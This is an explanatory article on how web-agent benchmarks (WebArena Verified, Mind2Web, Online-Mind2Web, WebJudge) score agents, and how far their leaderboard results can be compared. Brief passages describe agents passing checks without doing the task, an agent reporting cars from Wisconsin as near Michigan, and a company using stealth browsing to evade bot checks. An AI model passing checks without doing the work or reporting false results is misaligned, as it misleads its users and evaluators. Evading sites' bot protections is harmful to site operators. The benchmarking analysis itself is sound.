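Unlike the old locators, the trace doesn't depend on page layout. A researcher can save it and check the run again later without starting the websites. If ServiceNow corrects a reference answer, anyone who has kept an agent's answers and traces can rescore them without running the agent again. Each result includes the software version and a *checksum*, or digital fingerprint, for both the tasks and the checking code, so readers can tell whether two scores come from the same edition.

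According to *WebArena Verified*, the audited version reduces false negatives, or false fails, by approximately 11% on the one baseline agent tested. This could be a relative reduction, in which case an agent with 55 false fails would still have about 49, or a drop of 11 percentage points, in which case the audit corrected around 90 verdicts in a full run of 812 tasks. The result can't be assumed to hold for other agents, because the four in the experts' review lost very different amounts.

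### What the new answer format asks of an agent

Instead of an answer in ordinary words, the audited version requires one in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, with four fields:

- the type of task: retrieve, navigate or mutate (change something)
- a status, which is either success or one of several error codes
- the retrieved data, if there is any
- an explanation of any error

The agent therefore has to classify the task as well as do it. ServiceNow argues that this shows whether the agent understood the request. On some tasks, the original checker looked only at which page the agent had reached, so an agent asked for a piece of information could pass just by opening the page where it appears. The new checker fails that agent because the agent reported "navigate" when the task needed "retrieve".

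That seems right when the user is waiting for an answer, but an agent can also do everything the user wanted and then choose the wrong label. "Show me my most recent order" could reasonably be a request to open a page or to report its contents. The user would be happy with the open page, but the checker could fail the agent for its label. The audit should have reduced the number of ambiguous instructions, but the format makes any that remain more likely to cause a wrong verdict.

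The error codes are more demanding than "N/A" because they distinguish between something that doesn't exist, something the user has no permission to do, an action the site doesn't allow and data the site won't accept. For OneStopShop's missing contact number, "not found" is the natural choice. An agent can no longer pass by doing nothing, because an empty reply isn't valid JSON. But an agent can now correctly recognise a task as impossible and still fail by giving the wrong reason. Whether that is a false fail depends on what the benchmark is supposed to test. A user might care a lot whether a file is missing or private, but an agent that stops in either case has avoided making something up.

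A list of error codes could also make agents give up too easily, as the hint about impossible tasks did with GPT-4 in 2023. Recent models may be less prone to this, but testing them with and without the list would be worthwhile.

ServiceNow says that modern models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON. This is plausible for the large models at the top of the rankings, but it may be less true of small models or of agents trained to answer in a sentence. For them, a low score could partly reflect trouble with the format. A scaffold can convert the model's answer into JSON, but then the score also depends on how well the conversion works.

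### Scores in late 2026

The leaderboard site Steel.dev collects results for the original WebArena, mostly from the agents' own developers. In October 2026 it listed 52 systems. The top three are shown below, along with three results on the audited version of WebArena.

| Version | Agent | Success rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | WebTactix, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.3% | February 2026 |
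| Original | OpAgent, with Gemini 3 Pro and a second model | 71.6% | January 2026 |
| Original | ColorBrowserAgent, with GPT-5 | 71.2% | December 2025 |
| Audited | NorthCUA-Pro | 73.9% | 2026 |
| Audited | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | March 2026 |
| Audited | GPT-5.2 | 65.4% | March 2026 |

The figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. GPT-5.4 worked from screenshots and the *DOM*, the browser's internal outline of a page's elements. Both results are several months old, so they are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

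Even the scores for the original version aren't fully comparable. WebTactix's reported results are 594 passes, 205 failures and 13 tasks marked N/A. Its score is 74.3% if the 13 are left out, as they were in the reported calculation, and 73.2% if all 812 tasks are counted. cotomi Act's reported score of 75.7% would put it first, but people corrected the automatic verdicts. Given the false fails found in the experts' review, a hand-checked score could easily be several points higher than an automatic one for the same runs.

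Step limits also differ. In October 2026, NVIDIA reported results for two copies of its Nemotron 3.5 Bolt model with a limit of 100 steps, whereas the original scaffold stopped after 30. The copy that NVIDIA had compressed to save memory scored 50.86%, and the full-precision copy scored 50.25%. Compression normally has no effect or makes a model slightly worse, so the compressed copy's five-task lead is probably chance. OpAgent's lead over ColorBrowserAgent is even smaller, at about three tasks.

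NorthCUA-Pro's 73.9% falls between WebTactix's scores under the two methods of calculation, but the results aren't directly comparable because the tests used different checkers, different answer formats and, in some cases, different instructions. Testing WebTactix on the audited version could raise its score by removing false fails, or lower it by removing false passes and requiring an answer format that the agent wasn't designed for.

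There is no standard correction either. In the experts' review, a conversion based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results would have been badly wrong for Qwen2.5-VL. The only reliable way to compare an agent from the upper half of the table with one from the lower half is to run both on the same version. The new checker will rarely work on old runs, because it needs a structured answer and a network trace, and the original WebArena required neither.

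## What does Mind2Web count as a correct step and a correct task?

Mind2Web compares an agent's choices with a recording of one person doing the same task, so what a pass means depends on how people made the recordings and what the agent sees before each choice.

### How workers recorded the tasks

Deng and colleagues picked three to five popular sites in each of their 31 domains. ChatGPT generated 50 example tasks for each site, and each worker saw ten of them before proposing up to five new ones. The researchers rejected proposals that were too similar to the examples. A task had to involve several rounds of interaction and state the goal without listing the steps, as in "What is the weather for New York tomorrow?"

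Workers then demonstrated the tasks in a browser with recording software. They first practised without recording, learned their way around the site and closed any pop-ups, then returned to the home page and started again. At each step, the worker clicked an element, and the software held back the click until the worker chose an operation from a menu. One option was a fake click, which the software recorded as an ordinary click but didn't send to the site. This let workers show how to post a comment or schedule an appointment without actually doing so.

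The researchers checked all 2,411 demonstrations, dropped 61 and kept 2,350. They edited 390 task descriptions to match what the worker had done, and removed unnecessary steps from 187 tasks. Someone new to a site might open a wrong menu, but the recordings are tidier than ordinary browsing because the workers had already practised and the researchers cut detours that remained. An agent that has never seen the site has to match these edited recordings.

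### What the agent sees and predicts

For each step, Mind2Web stores the page as it was just before the worker acted. The files include the page's HTML, its layout and a log of the network traffic, which might allow researchers to replay parts of the site. Deng and colleagues removed invisible elements and ones that carry little meaning from the HTML before giving it to their own agents. This cut the average page from 1,135 elements to 580.

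Cleaning a page sometimes removes the element the agent needs. In the training data, cleaning kept the correct element 94.7% of the time. OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State research group behind Mind2Web, warns in the dataset's description that a step's list of correct elements may be empty for this reason. An agent that works from the cleaned page can't get such a step right.

The agent receives the task, the current page and the previous actions, then predicts a target element and an operation. The operation can be clicking, typing or selecting a menu option. Typing and selecting also need a value, such as "New York". Hovering over an element and pressing Enter both count as clicks. The agent has no action for scrolling, going back or giving an answer. It then moves on to the next stored page, whatever it predicted.

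### Four scores for one task

Mind2Web has four measures:

- *Element accuracy* is the share of steps on which the agent picks an acceptable element.
- *Operation F1* measures how closely the words of the predicted operation and value match the recorded ones.
- *Step success rate* is the share of steps with both the right element and exactly the right operation.
- *Task success rate* is the share of tasks in which every step succeeds.

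More than one element can be acceptable, because clicking a button and clicking the text inside it usually have the same effect. The scoring program accepts the nearest clickable element around the one the worker chose, along with everything visible within that element's borders. It doesn't accept a second button elsewhere on the page that does the same job.

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, spell out how operation F1 works. If $T_p$ is the set of words in the prediction and $T_r$ the set in the recording, then

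$$P=\frac{|T_p\cap T_r|}{|T_p|},\qquad R=\frac{|T_p\cap T_r|}{|T_r|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is the share of predicted words that are in the recording, and $R$ is the share of recorded words that the agent predicted. A step succeeds only if $F_1$ is 1 and the agent selected the correct element.

Suppose the task is to find used Toyotas near Columbus, Ohio, with the cheapest first.

| Step | Recording | Agent's prediction | Element | Operation F1 | Step success |
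|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type "Columbus Ohio" in the location box | Type "Columbus" in the location box | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | Select "Toyota" from the list of makes | The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Click "Search" | Click "Advanced search" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Select "Lowest price" from the sort menu | The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 75% | 95% | 50% |

In step 1, both predicted words ("type" and "Columbus") are in the recording, so $P=1$. The recording has a third word, "Ohio", so $R=2/3$ and $F_1=0.8$. The step fails, although many sites would accept "Columbus" and show the same cars. Because two steps failed, task success is 0.

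Deng and colleagues average the three single-step measures within each task and then across tasks, so a step in a two-step task counts seven times as much as one in a 14-step task.

Operation F1 is the least informative of the four metrics. In step 3, the agent gets full marks for clicking, even though it clicked the wrong element. Most recorded operations are clicks, and *Ponder & Press* (2024) reports that answering "click" at every step gives an operation F1 of over 80% on all three test sets of Multimodal-Mind2Web, a later version with screenshots. On the same version, *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) reports an operation F1 of 65.9% to 75.7% for a model trained on Mind2Web, which is lower than the score for always answering "click".

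Agents that work from screenshots need a slightly different test, because they choose a point on the screen instead of an element from the HTML. *Bel* (2026) counts the choice as correct if the point falls inside the target element, and requires any typed value to match the recording, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. If the screenshot doesn't show the element, the step counts as a failure.

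### The agent always gets the correct history

In the example, the agent's click on "Advanced search" would have opened a form on a real site, probably with no sort menu. In Mind2Web, the agent still sees the search results at step 4, because that is the page the worker had reached. The last entry in its list of previous actions is also a click on "Search". The agent picks the right option from the sort menu and gets credit for a step it might never have reached on its own.

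Mind2Web scores each step separately, "with the ground truth action history provided". This raises the step success rate, because a mistake never makes a later step harder, but it lowers the task success rate, because the agent has no chance to correct a mistake. In WebArena, an agent could go back from the advanced form, click "Search" and still pass.

A correct history may also make the model less likely to make new errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Adding up numbers is very different from using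 a website, but if the effect carries over, Mind2Web's rule inflates the scores of models that answer straight away more than those of reasoning models.

Mind2Web therefore never makes an agent deal with an earlier mistake, so it can't measure recovery, which varies a lot between agents. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested recovery on desktop computer tasks in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*. They replayed a run up to and including a mistake, or a few steps past it, and then let another agent take over. When the new agent took over right after the mistake, GPT 5.1 completed 23.4% of the tasks and Qwen3-VL-Plus 55.1%. When it took over five steps later, they completed 11.2% and 33.5%.

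Mind2Web also does not test exploration. Opening a menu just to see what is in it can be sensible on an unfamiliar site, but Mind2Web marks this as an error unless the worker did the same. Zheng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Mind2Web, objected that the task success rate left no room for exploration or error correction, and they reported only the other three measures in their main offline results. *UItron* (2025) describes the same limitation in offline tests on mobile apps, where any failed step fails the task, while agents on working apps can explore and recover.

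The agent doesn't have to decide when to stop either, whereas in WebArena it does. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) notes that each Mind2Web task has a fixed number of steps, so the test ends when the recording does. An agent that would have gone on to contact a seller about the cheapest Toyota gets the same score as one that would have stopped at the list.

### From steps to whole tasks

Since one wrong step fails the task, it isn't surprising that Deng and colleagues' model with 52.0% of steps right passed only 5.2% of whole tasks. Sinha and colleagues give the simplest formula for such a gap. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a task has $t$ steps, it completes the task with probability $p^t$. The formula assumes that the agent can't correct itself, that $p$ is the same at every step, and that an error at one step says nothing about the others. Mind2Web's rules guarantee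 only the first of these assumptions. With its average of 7.3 actions per task,

$$0.52^{7.3}\approx 0.008 = 0.8\%.$$

That would be about two of the 252 tasks in the test set for familiar websites. The model passed 13.

Short tasks explain much of the difference. If half the tasks had three steps and half had twelve, the average would be 7.5. With $p=0.52$, an agent would pass 14% of the short tasks and almost none of the long ones, or 7% overall. Putting the average length into the formula gives only 0.7%.

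Mind2Web does have many short tasks. Zheng and colleagues sorted 90 of its test tasks by length and found 37 with one to four actions, 35 with five to nine, and 18 with ten to eighteen. Even if every task had the greatest length in its group, independent errors would give a task success rate of

$$\frac{37(0.52)^4+35(0.52)^9+18(0.52)^{18}}{90}\approx 3.1\%.$$

The 90 tasks come from all three test sets, so this is only a rough guide to the 252. But it shows that 0.8% is far too low a baseline, even without considering whether some tasks are easier for other reasons.

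Errors can also cluster. Suppose two agents each get half the steps right on 100 four-step tasks. One gets every step right in 50 tasks and every step wrong in the rest, so its task success rate is 50%. The other makes two errors in every task and scores 0%. A model may handle one website's layout well and another's badly, which would bring its results closer to the first pattern. A habit that conflicts with the recorded actions can bring them closer to the second.

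*ScribeAgent*, a 2024 web agent, seems to have had this tendency. The table compares its larger version with two models from Deng and colleagues on the same test set.

| Model | Step success rate | Task success rate | Tasks passed out of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 52.0% | 5.2% | 13 |
| ScribeAgent-Large | 51.2% | 0% | 0 |
| Flan-T5-L | 50.3% | 7.1% | 18 |

According to *ScribeAgent* (2024), the agent tended to click on a text box before typing in it, whereas the correct action in Mind2Web is to type straight away. It also often picked an element inside the recorded one, or another that did the same thing. Deng and colleagues' scoring should accept many elements inside the recorded one, but *ScribeAgent* reports that these choices still counted as errors. A looser comparison raised the agent's task success rate and element accuracy by 8% on average. The two Flan-T5 models had trained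 on Mind2Web's recordings, so they had a chance to learn the workers' habits. The smaller one passed five more tasks than the larger one despite getting fewer steps right, but that difference could easily be chance.

Many failed tasks came close to passing. In Zheng and colleagues' 90-task sample, Flan-T5-XL passed four tasks under the normal rule and 22 when they allowed one wrong step, so 18 of the 86 failed tasks had only one wrong step. Allowing an error makes the shortest tasks very easy, and a one-step task passes automatically.

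The same formula shows why the task success rate gives little information about weak agents. With 7.3 independent steps, raising step success from 52% to 60% would raise task success only from 0.8% to 2.4%, while raising it from 90% to 95% would raise task success from 46% to 69%. An agent would need to get about 91% of steps right to pass half the tasks.

### MindAct and its list of 50 candidates

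Even the cleaned pages were too long for many language models in 2023, so Deng and colleagues built a two-stage agent called MindAct. In the first stage, a small language model, DeBERTa, scores every element on the page by how well it fits the task and the previous actions, and the top 50 are kept. In the second, a larger model answers multiple-choice questions, each with up to five of the 50 elements and a "none of the above" option. The elements it picks go into new questions until only one is left or the model has rejected them all. The larger model also chooses the operation to perform.

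The smallest Flan-T5 model got 17.5% of steps right when it had to write out the target element itself, and 41.0% when it chose from a list with MindAct. But if DeBERTa leaves the right element out of the 50 candidates, the larger model can't choose it. DeBERTa included it 88.9% of the time for new tasks on familiar websites, 85.3% for new websites and 85.7% for new domains.

These figures cap the step success rate of any model that uses the list. The effect on whole tasks is bigger. If DeBERTa's omissions were independent, a perfect second-stage model would complete about $0.889^{7.3}$, or 42%, of average-length tasks on familiar websites. The cap comes from MindAct rather than Mind2Web itself, so an agent that reads the whole page can exceed it. The omissions also don't explain most of the errors in 2023. Flan-T5-XL picked the right element on 55.1% of all steps, or about 62% of the steps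 where the list contained it.

The multiple-choice format can also mislead a model that hasn't trained on it. GPT-3.5 often chose "none of the above", apparently because it couldn't finish the task on the current page. Few pages in a multi-step task allow that, but the model only had to choose the next action. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests, includes a version of Mind2Web, and its developer suspects that the format favours models trained on it. GPT-4 got 41.7% of steps right in that version, compared with 36.2% in the original study. The original run covered only 50 tasks and gave GPT-4 ten candidates per step instead of 50, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

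Researchers still use short candidate lists. In 2026, Zhu, Qi and colleagues gave the model MiniMax-M2.1 ten candidates per step. It got 34.2% of steps right on the 252 tasks and passed nine of them. Their best method gave it a memory of lessons from earlier attempts at the same tasks, which raised the step success rate to 43.2% and the number of passes to twelve. *SKILL.nb* (2026) also reports low task success for every method it tested. Flan-T5-XL had a higher step success rate in 2023, but it had been trained on Mind2Web's recordings and chose from 50 candidates, so its higher rate doesn't show that it was better at using websites.

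## Do Mind2Web scores predict success on live websites?

### The same tasks on stored pages and live sites

In January 2024, Zheng and colleagues ran three agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, once on the stored pages and once on the real websites. The first agent used Flan-T5-XL trained on Mind2Web's recordings, and the second used GPT-4 without that training. The third was their own agent, SeeAct, which used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Given a screenshot, GPT-4V describes the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button, and then picks the matching element from a list. This second step is called *grounding*.

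On the live sites, a person watched each run, prevented harmful actions such as placing an order, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers left out tasks that need a login, updated expired dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked, so the two sets of tasks differed slightly. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Agent | Stored pages, no errors allowed | Stored pages, one error allowed | Live sites |
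|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 4 (4.4%) | 22 (24.4%) | 8 (8.9%) |
| GPT-4 | 1 (1.1%) | 11 (12.2%) | 12 (13.3%) |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 3 (3.3%) | 11 (12.2%) | 34 (37.8%) |
| SeeAct, with a person doing the grounding | 12 (13.3%) | 25 (27.8%) | 46 (51.1%) |

Of the three fully automatic agents, Flan-T5-XL came first on the stored pages and last on the live sites. Its one-task lead over SeeAct on the stored pages means little by itself, but the lead grew to 11 tasks when one error was allowed, and Flan-T5-XL also had a higher step success rate on all three of Mind2Web's test sets. On the live sites, SeeAct passed 26 more tasks than Flan-T5-XL, which is far too many to be chance. GPT-4 passed four more than Flan-T5-XL, a difference that could be chance.

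Much of the reversal comes from Mind2Web scoring each task against a single trajectory recorded by a worker. When SeeAct took a different route, it failed offline but could still complete the task on the real site. Flan-T5-XL was trained on the recordings, so it was more likely to match the worker's route.

Live sites were also harder for Flan-T5-XL because a wrong click led to the wrong page, and the agent had to navigate back. GPT-4V showed some ability to recover from errors. In one example, a site rejected a phone number because of its format, and GPT-4V identified the problem and proposed a correction.

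Deng and colleagues acknowledged the problem with alternative routes and recommended live tests with human help. They also expected agents trained on Mind2Web to transfer readily to live websites, because the stored pages were faithful copies of real ones. Flan-T5-XL's eight passes don't support that expectation, although a larger model trained on the same recordings might have done better.

Mind2Web scores poorly predicted which agent would do best on live sites, at least when one agent had trained on the Mind2Web recordings and another hadn't. They were more useful for comparing two versions of the same agent. For example, SeeAct scored higher on both stored pages and live sites when a person did its grounding.

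### How the tasks aged

Mind2Web's stored pages become outdated as the live websites change. About two years after Mind2Web came out, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, picked 650 of the original tasks at random and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference trajectory. Sites had changed their structure or dropped features that the tasks needed.

A task counted in the 47% may still be possible. If a shop moves its price filter to another menu, the recorded clicks no longer work, but an agent can still find the filter. These changes don't affect the stored pages, so offline scores from 2023 and 2026 are comparable. But as live sites change, offline scores become a poorer guide to how agents would perform on them.

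### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Mind2Web or SeeAct, used their review to build a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites instead of the stored 2023 pages in Mind2Web. Mind2Web 2 is a separate set of search tasks. Annotators in *AJ-Bench* (2026) graded answers to those tasks against written criteria.

Companies and researchers don't always say which version of Mind2Web they used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model completes tasks 1.9 times faster than its predecessor "on the Mind2Web benchmark", but doesn't give a version or a success rate. *StructAgent* (2026) also calls its test Mind2Web, but it uses a language model to judge whole runs, as Online-Mind2Web does, so its scores can't be compared with those from the offline version.

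Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Of these, 167 are original Mind2Web tasks, 24 are rewritten ones and 34 come from Mind2Web-Live, an earlier live version. The other 75 are new. Xue and colleagues left out ambiguous tasks, tasks that no longer worked and sites with strong protection against bots. They graded the tasks by the number of steps that a person needed:

| Difficulty | Steps | Tasks |
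|---|---|---|
| Easy | Up to 5 | 83 |
| Medium | 6 to 10 | 143 |
| Hard | 11 or more | 74 |

The benchmark's maintainers promised to replace tasks that stop working with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years may be based on slightly different sets of tasks.

One reason for a new benchmark was that reported success rates on WebVoyager, another live test, had reached around 90%. WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and a language model wrote many of its tasks. To test how hard these tasks were, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the website. It completed 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22 of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, it completed nearly half of the easy tasks but only about 3% of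 the hard ones.

For the main test, each agent started on the right website, with instructions not to use Google. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements. Four of the six agents completed 28% to 31% of the tasks. SeeAct, which ran on GPT-4o and was by then more than a year old, did as well as the other three in this group. The remaining two agents, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and OpenAI's Operator, completed 56.3% and 61.3%.

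The average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, so it could easily have scored near 90% on a benchmark made up mostly of short tasks.

The six agents weren't tested under the same conditions. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E had to stop after 25 steps, while Claude Computer Use 3.7 could take 50, so some of its lead may come from having more steps to recover from mistakes. Its extended reasoning was switched off to save money, which may have lowered its score.

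### How WebJudge decides

Having people judge 300 runs takes a lot of time, so Xue and colleagues also developed an automatic judge called WebJudge. One earlier judge received only the last screenshot and could miss an earlier mistake. WebVoyager's judge received all the screenshots, which could be more than it could process in a long run. It also received the agent's final answer, which could be wrong. In one case, Browser Use listed cars in Wisconsin and California as being near Kentwood, Michigan.

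WebJudge has three stages, illustrated here with the benchmark task of finding used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012 on the car site KBB, with the most expensive first.

1. A language model lists the *key points* in the task. Here they would be the make, used cars only, the years 2004 to 2012, and sorting by highest price.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score at least 3.
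3. The model reads the task, key points, selected screenshots and list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

Operator failed this task because it set the year range to 2001–2012. WebJudge's instructions are strict about filters. If the task asks for products under $50, filtering for products under $25 counts as a failure, even though every product shown is cheap enough. Typing all the requirements into a search box can also count as a failure, because the results might not meet them all. These rules make verdicts more consistent, but a user who got the right product wouldn't care how the agent found it.

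WebJudge's input doesn't include the agent's final answer. This protects it from false claims like the one about the cars, but it also means that wrong answers can go undetected. In one task, the agent must find the economy baggage allowance on Qatar Airways. An agent that opens the right page but reports the wrong weight could still pass. In this respect, Online-Mind2Web tests whether an agent can find information more than whether it can report it correctly.

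### What 85% agreement means

WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs when it used OpenAI's o4-mini as its model. The table shows how this affected each agent's score, with GPT-4o as the judge for comparison.

| Agent | People | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge with GPT-4o | Agreement, o4-mini and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 71.8% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 59.7% | 82.3% |
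| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 40.1% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 35.8% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 34.7% | 86.3% |

WebJudge's 85.7% agreement with human judges is less impressive given how often the agents failed. People marked about 70% of the runs by the four weaker agents as failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would agree with them about 70% of the time. WebJudge does much better, but it still gets about 43 verdicts in 300 wrong.

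The wrong verdicts partly cancel out, to a degree that varies by agent. The following counts are consistent with the percentages for the two best agents.

| | Operator | Claude Computer Use 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by people | 184 | 169 |
| False fails | −29 | −40 |
| False passes | +20 | +13 |
| Passed by WebJudge | 175 | 142 |

WebJudge made a similar number of mistakes on both agents, 49 and 53, but it more than doubled Operator's lead, from 15 tasks to 33. It also moved Agent-E from last to second among the four weaker agents, which human graders had scored within three points of one another. WebJudge can therefore distinguish an agent that completes 60% of tasks from one that completes 30%, but a lead of a few points may be entirely due to the judge's errors.

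Scores also depend on the model WebJudge uses. Switching the judge from o4-mini to GPT-4o raised Operator's score by 13.5 points on the same runs, so OSU NLP, which maintains the official leaderboard, asks everyone to use o4-mini.

Later tests of WebJudge's accuracy had different results. *StructAgent* compared a similar judge, running on a different model, with human judgments on 150 runs. The judge agreed with people on 129 runs, wrongly failed 14 and wrongly passed 7, much like the original. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reported a false positive rate of at least 22% for WebJudge on a new collection of runs, and close to zero for its own judge. By comparison, WebJudge passed 17% of Operator's failed runs and 10% of Claude's in the counts above.

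*WebRetriever* (2026) presents NavEval, a judge that also checks the requests the browser sends to the website, which show whether a filter was applied. NavEval's verdicts matched human judgments on 97.0% of runs, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge. The comparison covers SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, but not Operator or Claude Computer Use 3.7, the two agents for which WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments least often.

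Even with an accurate judge, the measured gap between two agents can depend heavily on which reasonable question the judge is asked. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used saved runs from Lù and colleagues' collection, which includes WebArena but not Online-Mind2Web. They asked judge models first whether each agent had probably completed the task, and then whether the record supported that conclusion. With one judge, switching to the second question shrank the lead of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet over one based on Qwen2.5-VL from 8.33 points to 1.33. With another judge, the lead fell only from 9.50 to 7.50.

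Wang and colleagues suggest having people judge both agents on a random sample of tasks, and using the automatic judge to correct for an unrepresentative sample:

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y_S + \hat\beta\,(\bar Z - \bar Z_S).$$

Here $\bar Y_S$ is the lead on the sample according to people, $\bar Z_S$ is the judge's lead on the same sample, and $\bar Z$ is the judge's lead on all tasks. The weight $\hat\beta$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. Suppose people give agent A a lead of 4 points on 50 tasks. The judge gives A a lead of 10 points on those tasks but only 6 on the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to favour A. With a weight of 0.5, the corrected lead is $4+0.5(6-10)=2$ points. In their tests, the corrected lead was more accurate than the lead from the 50 human comparisons alone.

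### Who judged the scores of 2026

The official leaderboard ranks human and automatic verdicts separately. OSU NLP has outsourced the human reviews, and Careerflow offers a service, described in *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*, in which several reviewers judge each task before the company submits the result. Many of the best-known scores come from neither route. The table combines results from Steel.dev's list with a few from other sources.

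| Agent | Judged by people | WebJudge | Another or unspecified judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | | | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | | | 92.8% |
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | |
| SeeAct with GPT-5 | | | 42.3% |

The four agents with both human and WebJudge scores show why the columns shouldn't be merged. Gemini 2.5 led Claude 4.5 by 14 points in the human scores but trailed it by two in the WebJudge scores. The average gap between the two kinds of score is about 11 points, nearly three times the gap in the 2025 study. All eight scores come from Yutori, the company that makes Navigator.

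Müller reports the 97% in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*. He runs Browser Use, which built both the agent and the judge. The agent can write Python programs to extract data from a page, and Müller argues that a judge that relies on screenshots would wrongly treat some of this data as made up. That is a good reason to build a new judge, but Browser Use wants a high score and also decided what counts as a pass, so the result needs an outside check. The company has published its prompts, results and verdicts, so others can do this.

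OpenAI reports 92.8% for GPT-5.4, which worked from screenshots alone. According to Müller, OpenAI didn't publish its judge or its results for individual tasks. The 92.8% can't come from a single run of all 300 tasks, because 278 passes would be 92.7% and 279 would be 93.0%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks.

Leaving out tasks can raise an agent's ranking. Steel.dev reports a score of 90.53% for ABP, an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.6, while Müller reports 86%. Both scores are consistent with 258 passes, out of 285 tasks for Steel.dev and 300 for Müller, so excluding 15 tasks would explain the whole difference.

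Princeton University's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, has much lower scores. SeeAct with GPT-5 leads with 42.3%, while another entry with the same model has 32.0%. The leaderboard has stopped adding new models, so it is useful only as a record of 2025. Steel.dev's list also lacks the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Agents have clearly improved since Operator scored 61.3%. Navigator's 78.7% is the highest human-judged score in the table, and the newest models may well do better. It is much harder to say whether Browser Use Cloud is better than GPT-5.4, because their four-point difference is smaller than the effect of changing the judge.

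### Repeatable tests or real websites

Stored pages let another researcher repeat a test exactly, even years later. On live websites, an agent can take any valid route and try to recover from a mistake, but two agents tested a month apart may face different pages, prices and pop-ups.

Websites also block agents. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that bot checks became more common as one address sent more requests. The researchers therefore ran only one task at a time on each site and waited two minutes before starting another there. They also removed outdated tasks and nine sites that blocked agents, which cut Online-Mind2Web from 300 tasks to 280. Their agent's score barely changed, rising from 25.7% to 26.1%. On WebVoyager, similar exclusions raised it from 60.3% to 69.2%.

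Companies can also try to keep their agents from being blocked. Müller says that Browser Use added "the stealthiest browser infrastructure", whereas the agent in *Back to Basics* never tries to get past a bot check. Users may want an agent that doesn't get blocked, but avoiding blocks can raise its score even if the model is no better at using websites.

Rosset and colleagues give each run two scores, one for process and one for outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because the site requires a login gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. The process score is more useful for comparing agents, and the outcome score is closer to what the user experienced.

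Real websites also limit the choice of tasks, since researchers can't let an agent place real orders. WebArena avoids this problem by using copies of websites, but it has only a handful of them.

Nobody can repeat a live run exactly, but researchers can save its screenshots and actions and judge them again later. OSU NLP has published the human verdict on each task and WebJudge's results, so a researcher who can run only part of Online-Mind2Web can still compare a new agent with earlier ones on the same tasks.

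## What does SWE-bench Verified ask for, and how were its 500 tasks chosen?

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent starts with a project's code as it was just before one of 500 past changes, most of them bug fixes, and has to make the change itself. The benchmark uses the original developers' tests to decide whether the agent's version works. Researchers can restore the old code because GitHub stores earlier versions, which makes software much easier to preserve than a live website.

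### Issues, pull requests and unit tests

To address an issue (a bug report or feature request), a developer edits a copy of the code and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add the edits to the project. The project's maintainers review it, often ask for changes, and *merge* it into the official code if they are satisfied.

A *unit test* is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program and checks the result. For a function that adds numbers, a test might check that 2 and 3 give 5. Large projects have thousands of tests, and developers run them after a change to see whether it broke anything. A developer who fixes a bug often adds a test for it in the same pull request. SWE-bench depends on this habit because it uses those tests to check solutions to its tasks.

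### The kernS bug

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy normally multiplies out `2*(x + y)` to get `2*x + 2*y`. Its function `kernS` reads a formula from text without multiplying out such brackets. A user found that `kernS` crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)` and posted an issue titled "kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment", with the error message and a few lines of code that reproduce the crash.

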